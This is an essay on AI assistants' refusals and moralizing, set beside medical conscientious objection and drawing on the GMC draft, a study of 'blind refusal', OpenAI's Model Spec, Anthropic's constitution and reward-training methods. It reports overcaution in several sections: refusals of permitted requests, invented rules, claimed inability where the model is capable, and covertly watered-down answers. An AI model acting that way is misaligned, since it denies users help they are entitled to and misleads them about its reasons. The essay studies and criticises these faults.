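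The GMC may soon make it harder for doctors to refuse to provide a treatment. Under its *Revised Personal beliefs and medical practice guidance draft for consultation* (2026), doctors would have to provide the treatment themselves if the patient had no reasonable alternative, unless they had a legal right to object, which UK law gives them for abortion and IVF. The draft keeps the rule against implying judgment of the patient. According to Our Duty of Care's *Briefing notes for GMC consultation* (2026), the existing guidance is 13 years old and the consultation ran until 11 June. Objecting doctors are alarmed, and Catholic Medical Quarterly (2026) says the draft "effectively deletes conscientious objection" and predicts that employers will tell objectors that nobody else can do the job.

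The GMC, then, lets doctors refuse openly if they direct the patient elsewhere, and discourages moral comment. Savulescu and Schuklenk want nearly the reverse. They think it is wrong for couples to destroy spare IVF embryos that could go to other infertile couples or to research. A specialist who agrees, they say, should use evidence to try to persuade the couple, but destroy the embryos if the couple still wants that. In their view, doctors shouldn't deny patients a legal service over which the profession has a monopoly. They say that Sweden, which gives employees no legal right to conscientious objection, hasn't run short of medical students. They also think that referral makes no sense as a compromise, since anyone who believes that abortion is murder shouldn't refer patients to a colleague who will perform one.

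Snyder Belousek (2026), in *Do not harm*, tries to refute the claim that conscientious objection is incompatible with a doctor's professional duties. He constructs an example of a refusal based on conscience that fulfils the duty not to harm patients' health just as well as a parallel refusal based on professional standards. If his argument succeeds, some conscientious objections are compatible with being a good doctor, though each objection still needs its own defence.

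### Does an assistant have a conscience to protect?

The usual reason for tolerating objectors is to protect their moral integrity. Wicclair explains that some moral beliefs are part of a person's sense of identity, and acting against them can bring guilt, shame and loss of self-respect. This reason doesn't cover lesser qualms. In *Physician exercise of conscience* (2022), the American Medical Association similarly supports latitude for deeply held beliefs that are central to doctors' identities.

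An assistant may have no such beliefs and may be unable to feel shame, in which case this argument gives no reason to let it refuse. Anthropic still allows for something similar in the constitution it wrote for Claude. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, describes conscientious objection as built into the system and quotes Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes that protect others. (Rozenshtein now works at Anthropic.) The comparison supports fewer refusals than the word "conscience" suggests, since codes that protect third parties wouldn't justify a contractor's refusal to build kitchens for meat-eaters.

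Perhaps the conscience behind a refusal belongs to the company that makes the assistant. The philosopher Roger Crisp describes a talk in which Xavier Symons defended conscientious objection by institutions such as Catholic hospitals. Symons argued that institutions can be agents with moral commitments, and that if a hospital is open about which services it won't provide, the state is responsible for making them available. Chua and Symons, in *Three arguments against institutional conscientious objection*, develop an account of what an institution's conscience could be. Crisp replies to Symons that even an individual's right to object has limits. He suggests that a patient who knows that pregnancy would kill her might be entitled to emergency contraception from the only doctor on duty.

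A developer that publishes its rules can make Symons's argument up to a point, but no state has undertaken to supply the answers that assistants withhold. An objecting doctor also affects only the patients of one practice, who may be able to see a colleague, whereas a developer's objection affects millions of users at once. Rozenshtein describes the values in Claude's constitution as distinctly Western and liberal, and points out that Claude's users live all over the world. Scale weakens the argument from conscience, because the inconvenience to users grows while the number of consciences at stake stays small, but it doesn't weaken the argument from harm, since a dangerous answer would also reach millions.

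Many of an assistant's refusals look more like what Wicclair calls profession-based refusals, in which a doctor appeals to the standards of medicine rather than to personal belief. Refusing to write phishing emails is an example. But no equivalent of the General Medical Council sets standards for all AI developers, so what looks like a professional norm may be one company's preference.

The GMC's conditions are easier to apply to AI assistants than the argument from integrity, because they exist for the patient's sake and don't depend on what the doctor feels. An assistant could object to tasks but not to types of people, announce its objections in advance, say openly when it is declining, suggest where else to look, and pass no judgment on the user. All of this takes little effort, and for foie gras it might take one extra sentence recommending a French cookbook.

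### Refusing to help people break bad rules

The defences based on harm and complicity assume that the user is asking for help with something wrong. Pattison and colleagues tested models on requests for help breaking bad rules. They call the typical response "blind refusal," meaning that the model declines without regard to whether the rule is defensible.

They identified four broad reasons why a rule might not deserve obedience: the authority behind it is illegitimate, its content is indefensible, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a compelling case for an exception. They combined these with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview then wrote 1,290 requests, including a control group in which the rule was fair. In each request, the user had to ask for help breaking the rule, because a request for help drafting a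 complaint would have been too easy to satisfy.

Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the answers without information about which model had produced them. It counted an answer as help only if it contained advice the user could act on to get round the rule. Everything else was either a flat refusal or a deflection, which offered sympathy, general information or alternatives but left the user unable to do what they had asked. Two human reviewers agreed closely with its sorting on a sample of 200. The models' refusal rate of about three in four includes the deflections, some of which probably resemble safe completions. In a newsletter about the work, Pattison and colleagues say that models often fall back on advising users to confront the authority openly or use official channels.

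Models distinguished somewhat between fair and bad rules, helping with 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules and 24.6% of requests to evade bad ones. They refused 59.6% of the bad-rule requests that an automated check did not flag as involving dangerous information. Potential harm is a much weaker justification for these refusals than for refusals among the 57.4% of bad-rule requests that the check did flag.

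More surprisingly, models often considered whether the rule deserved compliance, doing so in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases and 56.5% of the refusals. GPT-5.4 credited models with this more often than the human reviewers did, so the true figures are probably lower. A tenant might therefore be told why the landlord's rule could be unfair and still get no help with it.

A model can help more often without being better at distinguishing bad rules from fair ones. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of requests to evade bad rules, the highest rate of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped least with bad rules, in only 7.7% to 10.8% of cases. Pattison and colleagues thought Gemini and Claude did best, though no model both readily helped people evade bad rules and firmly refused to help them evade fair ones.

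Developers can partly defend refusals by pointing out that an assistant has only the user's word for the facts. The scenarios contained enough facts to show that the rule was unjust, but a real tenant may leave out the landlord's side. That is a good reason for caution when a mistake could injure someone, but a poor reason to refuse help with a silly club rule, where being fooled would do almost no harm. The scenarios covered only obvious injustices, so the results are weak evidence about rules that reasonable people dispute.

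People have traditionally used public forums to swap advice about getting round bad rules, and others could find it there later. Pattison and colleagues worry that this archive will stop growing if people ask assistants privately instead and the assistants refuse.

### When a comment is warranted

An unrequested moral comment is easiest to justify when the stakes are high and the user may have missed something. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a self-described tentative note based on a couple of days' work, proposes that the bar for raising a new consideration should depend on how much is at stake and how receptive the user is likely to be. Under this test, the assistant should probably mention something if a person with integrity would feel that they really ought to, but should hold back if the user would find it preachy, agenda-driven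 or irrelevant.

In one of Forethought's examples, a senator's aide asks which of a dozen health bills to prioritize, and wants ones that can pass and will be popular in the senator's state. In Forethought's ideal answer, the assistant recommends bills on those terms, adds, explicitly as a separate point, that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously even though it offers little political benefit, and then returns to the aide's question. When Forethought tried the question on existing assistants, a couple mentioned the bill's importance, but only in passing. Forethought thinks assistants comment too little on decisions this large.

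Forethought wants disagreement to be just as brief: "State your view, give your reason, and move on." The decision is the user's, so the assistant should then help unless doing so would break its rules about harm. In another example, an executive at OpenAI wants to justify giving very little computing power to the team working on AI safety. Ideally, the assistant says that many experts take the risks seriously, then offers an honest way to explain the small allocation. Savulescu and Schuklenk want something similar from doctors.

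The test seems to imply that an assistant should not bring up ethics when a cook asks how to sear foie gras, since the cook probably won't welcome a remark about ducks. But if force-feeding is as bad as activists believe, the stakes for the ducks are high, and many vegans of perfect integrity would feel obliged to say something. The test's result therefore depends on whose integrity the developer has in mind. Forethought's suggestion that assistants disagree more readily on the basis of uncontroversial principles, such as the common good, helps somewhat, because opposition to foie gras is controversial.

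Requiring the user to be receptive before an assistant comments is also awkward, because the people who most need a warning may be the least willing to listen. A manager who asks for help wording a dismissal may not want to hear that it looks like retaliation for a safety complaint, but the assistant should probably still say so once.

Honesty requires an assistant not to mislead people, but it doesn't require volunteering every relevant opinion. A cook who gets a recipe without moral comment hasn't been deceived. When moral views shape the assistant's advice, however, honesty requires it to disclose them. In an earlier exchange with the OpenAI executive, the ideal assistant recommends more computing power for safety research and admits that it is thinking partly of the benefit to society, not only of the company's near-term priorities. Likewise, an assistant that leaves foie gras off a list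 of French starters for ethical reasons should say so.

The remaining defence is respect, since Shiffrin and Galley gave reasons to think that arguing with someone can treat them as more capable than silently managing them would. The GMC's caution weighs against this defence, because patients depend on their doctors and may feel pressured by even a polite remark. A user who relies on an assistant for emotional support could be in a similar position, but a home cook is unlikely to be.

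### Explaining a refusal

A refusal without a reason tells the user very little. Slavkovik and colleagues cite a list of questions that a robot might ask before accepting an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it right now, whether its role obliges it to, and whether any norm forbids it. "I can't help with that" could mean a "no" to any of the first four or a "yes" to the last, so the user can't tell whether to rephrase, try again later, look elsewhere or complain. Slavkovik and colleagues think that machines must always justify their refusals, and that a refusal on ethical grounds should include both the norm and the reason it exists.

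But a moral reason can sound like a judgment of the person asking. Li and colleagues draw on research about how people explain their behavior, which suggests that claiming inability puts the responsibility on the speaker, citing a rule puts it on an outside authority, and giving a moral reason puts it on the person who asked.

| Reason | Example | Is it honest? | Is it respectful? |
|---|---|---|---|
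| Inability | "I don't know how to cook foie gras." | Only if true, which is unlikely | Doesn't criticize the cook, but hides a decision they might want to dispute |
| Rule | "My developer's rules exclude foie gras." | Yes, if the rule exists, though it doesn't explain the rule | Doesn't criticize the cook, and tells them whom to complain to |
| Moral judgment | "I won't help, because force-feeding is cruel." | Yes, if that is the real reason | Gives the cook something to argue with, but may sound like an accusation |

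Claiming inability is the gentlest way to refuse, and often the least honest. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused in policy-sensitive areas despite showing the relevant ability elsewhere. An assistant that can explain how to sear a duck breast can also explain how to sear a duck's liver. If it claims it can't, the cook may waste time rephrasing the question.

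Citing a rule looks evasive, and Li and colleagues describe it as a way of shirking responsibility. That criticism is less fair to an assistant than to a human official who hides behind a policy they could question, because the assistant's policy really is somebody else's. The bigger risk is that the rule doesn't exist. A developer may have trained an assistant to avoid a subject without ever writing a rule about it, and an assistant that then says "my guidelines don't allow this" is making up a rule.

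The GMC's advice to doctors suggests that an assistant can give a moral reason without accusing the user, just as a doctor can explain an objection to a procedure and say nothing about the patient. An assistant could answer, "My developer doesn't let me give foie gras recipes, because it objects to force-feeding. Most classic French cookbooks have one." Some cooks will still hear disapproval in this, and Bayles would say that recommending the cookbook makes the developer complicit.

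Sometimes a developer has good reason to have an assistant explain less about a refusal. If a user asks for help making a poison, explaining in detail which step the assistant is leaving out and why it matters could help a poisoner. A short reason, such as "I won't help with making poisons," is enough.

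## What developers tell their models

AI developers write their own rules on refusal, whereas doctors get theirs from a regulator. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* for the researchers and labellers who create its training data. Anthropic published the other long document of this kind, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026, and wrote it mainly for Claude to read.

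These documents are good evidence of what a company considers a fault in an answer, but weaker evidence of what its models do. OpenAI concedes in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring how well the models follow them.

### From one sentence to safe completion

Under OpenAI's original rule, refusals should be one sentence long and "never be preachy." The assistant also had to acknowledge that a request might have nuances it didn't understand. In a revision the following February, OpenAI (2025) dropped that acknowledgement and specified that the sentence should contain a brief apology and a brief statement that the assistant can't comply. It also ruled out comments by the assistant about itself, such as "I regret to inform you."

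Refusing without explanation became the standard, with exceptions for risky situations such as a user mentioning suicide. A user who got "Sorry, I can't help with that" wasn't lectured, but also wasn't told what the assistant objected to.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company switched to safe completion in September 2025, expecting more helpful and transparent answers. Under the October text, safe completion is the usual response, but a plain refusal is still right in some cases, such as when the user has openly stated an illicit purpose. The text rules out preaching in every case.

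OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample answers, which it marks as compliant or as violations, with an occasional middle grade for minor issues. Two of the samples on refusal style appear in both 2025 versions:

| Request | Approved in February 2025 | Approved in October 2025 | Marked down in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graphic sex scene | "Sorry, I can't do that." | Declines to write explicit sex and offers a version that fades to black | "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that." |
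| Racist jokes | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Declines, says it doesn't write racial insults, and offers other jokes | Says it can't condone racism, urges kindness and proposes celebrating diversity |

OpenAI reversed its advice on explaining refusals but still opposed preaching. The answers it approved grew longer, while the ones it condemned stayed the same. The earlier one-sentence rule had prevented preaching, but it had also prevented nearly everything else a refusal could include.

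OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. The December revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. With these users, the assistant should refuse violent or sexualized role play, among other things, and encourage parental involvement. The August revision covered how assistants should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and how clear they should be about their own limits. OpenAI's summaries of these revisions mention no change to the general rule on refusals.

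### "Can't," "won't" and racist jokes

OpenAI notes that the tone of "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" might come off as judgmental, even though the sentence contains no moral words. "Won't" presents the refusal as a choice, and "content like that" distances the assistant from the request. "Sorry, I can't do that" avoids both problems, but it is uninformative and slightly misleading, since the model could write the scene if OpenAI allowed it. The October answer is better because it at least states what the assistant can't write.

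The racist jokes are a harder case. The answer that OpenAI calls "definitely judgmental and preachy" begins, "I can't in good conscience condone racism. It's important to treat everyone with kindness." But the answer it approved in October also expresses a moral position. In it, the assistant says, "I don't write content that insults people based on race or ethnicity," and offers humor that works "without punching down."

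Both answers oppose racist jokes, but one is preachy, probably because it applies that value to the user. "I don't write" describes the assistant's own practice, whereas "It's important to treat everyone with kindness" tells the user how to behave. The preachy answer also misdescribes the request, replying as if the user had asked the assistant to approve of racism when they wanted jokes. It then proposes celebrating diversity, which wouldn't give the user a joke.

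By the criteria of Becker and colleagues, the preachy answer is clearly moralizing, because it invokes a value to support a demand. The approved answer makes no explicit demand, but it still expresses some judgment. "Punching down" means mocking people weaker than yourself, so an offer to avoid it implies that the request involved it. OpenAI apparently allows an assistant to explain its limits in moral terms, even if this implies some criticism, but not to instruct the user.

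Other examples fit this reading. In one, a user looking for a roommate in Brooklyn wants an ad that says "no white people." In the approved answer, the assistant writes the ad without that line and explains that the line would be discriminatory, but gives no advice on race relations.

Another user admits to taunting a kid at school for being gay and wants new taunts. The approved answer declines to write taunts about anyone's identity and offers to brainstorm jokes that don't put anyone down. It doesn't mention what the taunting might be doing to the victim. This restraint looks excessive, because the user has admitted to hurting a particular person and plans to continue. The case for speaking up when the stakes are high is much stronger here than in the example of the cook and the dead duck.

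### Comments on tasks the assistant performs

OpenAI also discourages moral commentary when the assistant does the task. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer mentions the industry's heavy regulation and provides the plan, while an answer that opens with ethical questions to consider is a violation. By the same reasoning, the foie gras recipe with unrequested moral commentary would probably be a violation too.

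OpenAI allows its models to raise moral considerations when the question invites them. An assistant asked whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder can say that adoption may save a life, as long as it also gives the advantages of breeders. OpenAI criticizes an answer that argues only for shelters because its moralistic tone "might alienate those considering breeders for valid reasons."

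One of OpenAI's examples conflicts with a simple ban on moral comment. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, OpenAI counts refusing as a violation. In the approved answer, the assistant first says that Stalin wasn't necessarily good in a moral sense, since his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, and then makes the argument. The user didn't ask for that judgment, so the answer moralizes, at least by the definition used here, though the remark is brief and few people would dispute it. Similarly, when users ask moral questions directly, OpenAI wants the assistant to generally take no side on euthanasia but to say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

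"Preachy" is a narrower term than "moralizing". Whether a response counts as preachy seems to depend on its length, its tone, how controversial its moral judgment is and whether the user asked for that judgment. This gives the assistant room to use common sense, but it also lets OpenAI decide which moral judgments are too obvious to count as preaching.

The assistant can even try to change a user's mind. If someone says they are thinking of joining ISIS, OpenAI wants the assistant to discourage them in a "non-moralizing, non-lecturing manner." In the approved answer, the assistant points out that many governments class ISIS as a terrorist organization, mentions its human rights abuses and the legal consequences of joining, and suggests talking to someone trustworthy. These facts are obviously meant to dissuade, but the answer may still avoid being a lecture because the assistant doesn't say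 what the user's interest in ISIS reveals about them.

Conversely, an answer can be judgmental without stating a judgment. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with their wife, and the approved answer is yes. Another answer calls it a personal choice but urges the user to consider whether it fits their values, and OpenAI describes that answer as "judgmental, discouraging, and not helpful."

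The same user then asks why the assistant won't write erotica for them. OpenAI approves of an answer that attributes the restriction to company policy, says that the policy may change, and offers to critique the user's own stories. Repeating "I can't help with that" is a violation, and so is arguing that the restriction is wise. The approved answer therefore tells the user who made the rule but doesn't defend it. Someone who agrees with Shiffrin that giving reasons shows respect might prefer that the assistant defend the rule, if the user has asked it to.

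OpenAI's rules also cover lecturing about practical matters. When a user complains that their parents grounded them for coming home 15 minutes late, OpenAI objects to the "almost lecturing tone" of a reply about learning responsibility. When another user asks for help with algebra while a television is on in the background, OpenAI calls it a "presumptuous judgment" to tell them to turn it off first. The advice is probably sound, but the objection is that the user didn't ask for it, which resembles philosophers' complaint that moralists lack the standing to criticize others.

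### What OpenAI lets the assistant refuse

OpenAI restricts preaching in general, but it regulates refusals by subject. The assistant should refuse a request only when the rules require it to. The subjects they forbid include sexual content involving minors, instructions for making weapons, private information about people, hateful content about protected groups, and political messages aimed at manipulating particular people. Foie gras isn't on the list, so refusing to provide a recipe for it would be a fault, with or without comment, unless some other instruction forbade the recipe.

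Most of the listed refusals have an obvious justification in preventing harm. One pair of examples has a different rationale. In the first, a user says that they are building a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, wants to buy enough explosives, and asks for its volume. The assistant should refuse. In the second, a user asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size, and the assistant should calculate it, which takes one line:

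V = (4/3)πr³ = (4/3)π × 1³ ≈ 4.19 cubic meters

Anyone can look up this formula, so withholding the answer would hardly delay a bomber. OpenAI says the assistant should refuse because helping someone who has stated an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose. Sulmasy has a similar worry that onlookers will take help as approval. In the approved refusal, the assistant apologizes and says it can't calculate quantities for explosives, without using moral language. But the decision to refuse is a moral one, so leaving moral commentary out of a refusal doesn't remove the values behind it.

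OpenAI recognizes that refusals can impose values. It describes forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and forbids the assistant to steer users towards its own conclusions. Its examples of steering include manipulation, selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics. It argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject implicitly endorses the status quo. By this reasoning, an assistant takes a side on force-feeding whether it condemns the practice or refuses to discuss it.

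OpenAI also gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it. Many of the bans on content are at the top level, where no instruction can override them. The rule against preachy refusals is a guideline, the lowest level. The context of a conversation can override it, so a user who wants a stern vegan coach can have one. OpenAI says it puts as many rules as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic, which makes sense if unwanted comments are objectionable mainly because the user hasn't consented to them.

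But a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can override the guidelines too, and its instructions outrank the user's. In one example, a business tells the assistant to speak as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks for the assistant's view gets an argument against the policy and, as OpenAI admits, may not know why. OpenAI trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market, but this is the same argument that users can switch, and it has the same limits here.

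Covert dilution is a fault by default, because the assistant must not mislead people, either with false statements or by withholding information that would change their understanding. For example, if a business allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles, the assistant should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. Giving kilometers without comment is a violation, even though the user could see the unit and convert it. The swapped recipe is much worse, because a cook who doesn't notice the chicken livers can't correct for them. In a passage on confidential instructions, OpenAI says that refusing to answer is better than lying by omission.

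### Anthropic's separate faults

Anthropic relies more on explanation than on graded examples. It prefers to cultivate good judgment, partly because it thinks that training a model on a narrow rule can change how it behaves elsewhere. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about self-protection than about the people it talks to. By the same reasoning, training Claude to add a cruelty warning to every foie gras recipe could make it condescending about other subjects.

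In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to help in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way," and wants it to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. This is close to Shiffrin's objection to paternalism.

Anthropic treats several kinds of excessive caution as separate faults. Claude can go wrong by refusing a reasonable request because of an unlikely harm, adding needless caveats, or moralizing when nobody asked for ethical guidance. It can also give a watered-down answer while pretending it is a full one, which Anthropic regards as a form of dishonesty. In the cook example, these faults cover all four answers that differ from the plain recipe. Because the faults are separate, completing the task doesn't excuse a lecture, nor does politeness excuse a needless refusal.

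Anthropic wants Claude to be open about declining a request but doesn't always require it to give reasons. Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. The GMC asks much the same of doctors. Slavkovik and colleagues would require a reason every time, and OpenAI's preference for safe completion usually means giving at least a brief one.

The two companies also see the assistant differently. OpenAI describes it as a tool and says that its goal is to assist humanity, not to shape it. Anthropic wants Claude to be a good and wise agent, and places ethics above helpfulness when they conflict. It still asks Claude to show something like a professional's reserve about other people's ethics. Claude can decline to do what it considers wrong, but should mostly keep its views on the user's life to itself.

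### Meta's phrase list and the "moral police"

Meta gave blunter instructions in the system prompt it suggested for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models from April 2025. The company told the model never to lecture people "to be nicer or more inclusive," never to use phrases that imply moral superiority, such as "it's important to" and "it's unethical to," and not to refuse political prompts.

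A list of phrases is easy to apply but is a poor guide to what counts as moralizing. A cooking tip such as "It's important to chill the foie gras before slicing" would break the rule. "No meal justifies that" moralizes without using any of the listed phrases, so only the more general ban on implying moral superiority would rule it out. Anyone who downloads the model can also replace the prompt, which Meta only suggested.

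People who rate answers also receive such rules. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors on Google and Meta projects were instructed to flag preachy responses. These ratings can be used as rewards in training, so a rater's idea of preachiness may affect an assistant more directly than a published principle does.

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended a plan to let verified adults generate erotica by saying the company was not "the elected moral police of the world." He was talking about what ChatGPT would refuse to write, though the remark is sometimes useful as a slogan against lecturing. A company can police morals without preaching, by withholding content. OpenAI's Model Spec, published later that month, still instructed the assistant not to write erotica outside contexts such as art and science, though OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow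 more.

### The ranking these rules imply

Together, the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic imply a rough ranking of responses. Full help is best when the request is acceptable. When it isn't, a safe completion is usually better than a bare refusal, and a bare refusal is better than one that lectures the user. Declining openly is better than secretly giving weakened help. The rules allow refusal for particular reasons and sometimes require it, but they almost always treat preaching as a fault, whatever the request.

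This doesn't mean that either company considers a lecture worse than a needless refusal. OpenAI marks both as violations without ranking them. The tobacco company example compares a plan with and without ethical questions, while the example of a roommate ad that excludes parents, which OpenAI permits, compares writing the ad with refusing. The Stalin example comes closest to a direct comparison, favoring an answer with a short moral remark over a refusal that also moralizes. Because both responses moralize, the example is weak evidence about whether a cook should prefer a lecture or a bare "no."

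The companies also have business reasons to dislike preaching. OpenAI objected to the answer about dogs because it might alienate people. When OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models in March 2026, it said it had reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends in response to user feedback, because these affect whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating. Anthropic says that it needs Claude to be helpful to operate as a company, and that commercial success is central to its mission.

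Commercial interest alone, without any concern for users' autonomy, could explain why developers' rules allow some refusals but forbid nearly all lecturing. A refusal can protect the developer from lawsuits and scandals, and one of OpenAI's stated goals for the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A lecture gives the developer little protection and annoys customers.

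There is evidence that the rules aren't merely commercial. Many users would never notice if an assistant covertly diluted its answers, so the practice should lose a company few customers, yet both companies condemn it. OpenAI also tells its assistant not to pursue revenue as a goal and not to flatter users, although people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimizing for users' benefit and not for revenue. The GMC, which has no customers to keep, is likewise stricter about doctors judging patients than about doctors declining openly.

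Still, users' annoyance doesn't reliably show which comments intrude on their autonomy. A vegan who asks about foie gras for a novel might enjoy a paragraph about cruelty and rate the answer highly. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have no reason to remove it for that user, even though it puts the same unrequested pressure on the vegan's judgment as on the cook's.

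## How training separates refusing from judging

A rule against preaching is only useful if a developer can train an assistant to stop judging users without changing what it refuses. Published training methods show that this is possible, mainly by scoring refusing and judging separately. But the scores have gaps, and some methods that make refusals more helpful also reward explanations that easily turn into lectures.

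### How self-criticism produced sermons

Anthropic's early assistants were evasive because the crowdworkers who rated their answers had rewarded evasion. An assistant would answer an objectionable question with something like "I can't answer that," and might keep saying it for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would still decline harmful requests but would always explain why.

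Their method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a provocative request, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, an AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its choices help train a reward model, which scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning so that the assistant becomes more likely to give answers that score well.

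The rewriting could go further than needed. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model offers tips. Its first rewrite drops the tips, calls stealing unethical and illegal, and suggests food banks. The next critique calls this answer perfect, but the procedure continues. A later critique recommends discouraging the crime "in stronger terms," so the third rewrite ends, "Please do not commit a crime." The fourth ends, "Always try to act in an ethical and respectful manner towards others." The later rewrites mostly changed the moralizing, since the first had already removed the harmful advice. Some of the principles also included instructions to point out harmful assumptions in what the user had said.

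When Bai and colleagues overtrained their models with reinforcement learning, some became too harsh towards people who sent harmful requests, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." In response, the researchers rewrote some of the AI judge's principles, and one now included the instruction to "try to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive." They thought this helped, but they did not report a measurement of the effect.

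Three of the 16 principles for comparing answers discourage a preachy, accusatory or condescending tone. The method picks a principle at random for each comparison, so these three would apply to fewer than one comparison in five. Most of the others favor the less harmful or more ethical answer, and a moralizing answer can do well by that standard.

The sample answers still contain lectures. When a user asks, "Can you trust Asians?", an older assistant apologizes and won't respond. The new assistant calls the stereotypes offensive, urges the user to learn about the harms of racism, and suggests therapy if they struggle with these issues. A rebuke may be fair here, but suggesting therapy assumes a lot from a four-word question.

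Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to the older ones, but Bai and colleagues had instructed them to choose explanation over evasion when two answers were equally harmless. The result is therefore weak evidence that people like these explanations.

### Scoring judgment separately

OpenAI's researchers tried narrower instructions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, worried that human raters without precise guidance would fall back on personal biases and make a model overcautious or judgmental. They also thought that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left an AI rater too much discretion. They therefore broke the desired behavior down into 21 propositions, which are simple statements that can be true or false of an answer. Examples include:

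- The answer contains a short apology.
- It says that the assistant can't comply.
- It is judgmental, meaning that it criticizes the user's request or values.
- It contains disallowed content.

A separate AI model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition, and the method uses the probability of "yes." The largest grader agreed with the researchers' labels for judgmental language 91.2% of the time. This task is easier than spotting moralizing in general because the proposition covers only criticism of the user's request or values.

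Which propositions are desirable depends on the type of response the request calls for:

- A hard refusal, for requests such as malware, should contain a brief apology, a statement that the assistant can't comply, and nothing more.
- A soft refusal, for users who mention harming themselves, should be sympathetic and gently encourage them to seek help. It should avoid urgent commands such as "You must do this immediately."
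- Compliance is right for acceptable requests, including those that merely sound dangerous.

For each type, the propositions sort answers into five classes: ideal, acceptable with minor faults of style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. A hard refusal that judges the user is unacceptable, while an answer with harmful content is disallowed, the worst class. Mu and colleagues give a simplified rule for human raters that follows the same order. A perfect refusal gets 7, and a harmful answer gets 1. Raters subtract a point from a refusal for each fault, such as judgmental language.

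The total reward for an answer adds these rules to an ordinary reward model's score:

R(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

Here p is the prompt and c is the completion. R_rm is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness alone. Each φ is a feature of the completion, such as the grader's probability that it is judgmental, and each w is that feature's weight. Hard refusals have 20 features, which are the probabilities of 15 propositions and of the five classes.

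Here is an invented example with only four features. A user asks for an email that will trick their aunt into revealing her bank password. The assistant tries out three answers:

- Neutral refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."
- Judgmental refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. Only a despicable person would steal from their own aunt."
- Harmful compliance: a convincing fake message from the aunt's bank.

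| | Weight | Neutral refusal | Judgmental refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Apologizes | +1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Refuses | +2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Is judgmental | −2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Contains disallowed content | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum of the features | | 2.5 | 0.9 | −4.5 |
| Total reward | | 3.5 | 2.1 | −1.5 |

The reward model alone ranks the fake message highest because it scores only helpfulness. Adding the rules puts the neutral refusal first, the judgmental refusal second, and the fake message last.

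If the weight on judgment were zero, the neutral refusal would score 3.7, the judgmental one 3.9, and the fake message still −1.5. The assistant would still learn to refuse, but it would also learn to insult the user. A developer can therefore change how an assistant refuses this request without changing whether it refuses.

Mu and colleagues don't usually choose the weights by hand. They use a model to write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one harmful answer. A short program then looks for weights that make each better answer beat each worse one by at least 1. For each pair, the penalty is:

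loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

With the weights in the table, the penalty for the two refusals is max(0, 1 + 2.1 − 3.5) = 0. With no weight on judgment, the penalty is 1 + 3.9 − 3.7 = 1.2, which leads the program to penalize judgment. Finding the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

### What the rules achieved and missed

Mu and colleagues measured how often their models refused harmful requests in the ideal style. For a medium-sized model trained only to be helpful, the figure was 0%. Fine-tuning a model partly on examples of ideal answers raised it to 56.2%, and reinforcement learning with the rules then raised it to 76.7%. But when reinforcement learning used only the helpfulness score, which took no account of style, the figure fell back to 0%, even though the model had learned from the same examples. The measure covers several faults besides being judgmental,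 so it doesn't show how much scolding the rules prevented.

Training on human ratings taught style even better, reaching 93.8%, but also made models refuse too much. In a test of larger models, the one trained with human safety ratings helped with 84.7% of acceptable requests and avoided unsafe answers every time. The one trained with rules helped with 97.0% of acceptable requests and avoided unsafe answers 97.3% of the time. Members of the research team judged these answers without knowing which model had written them.

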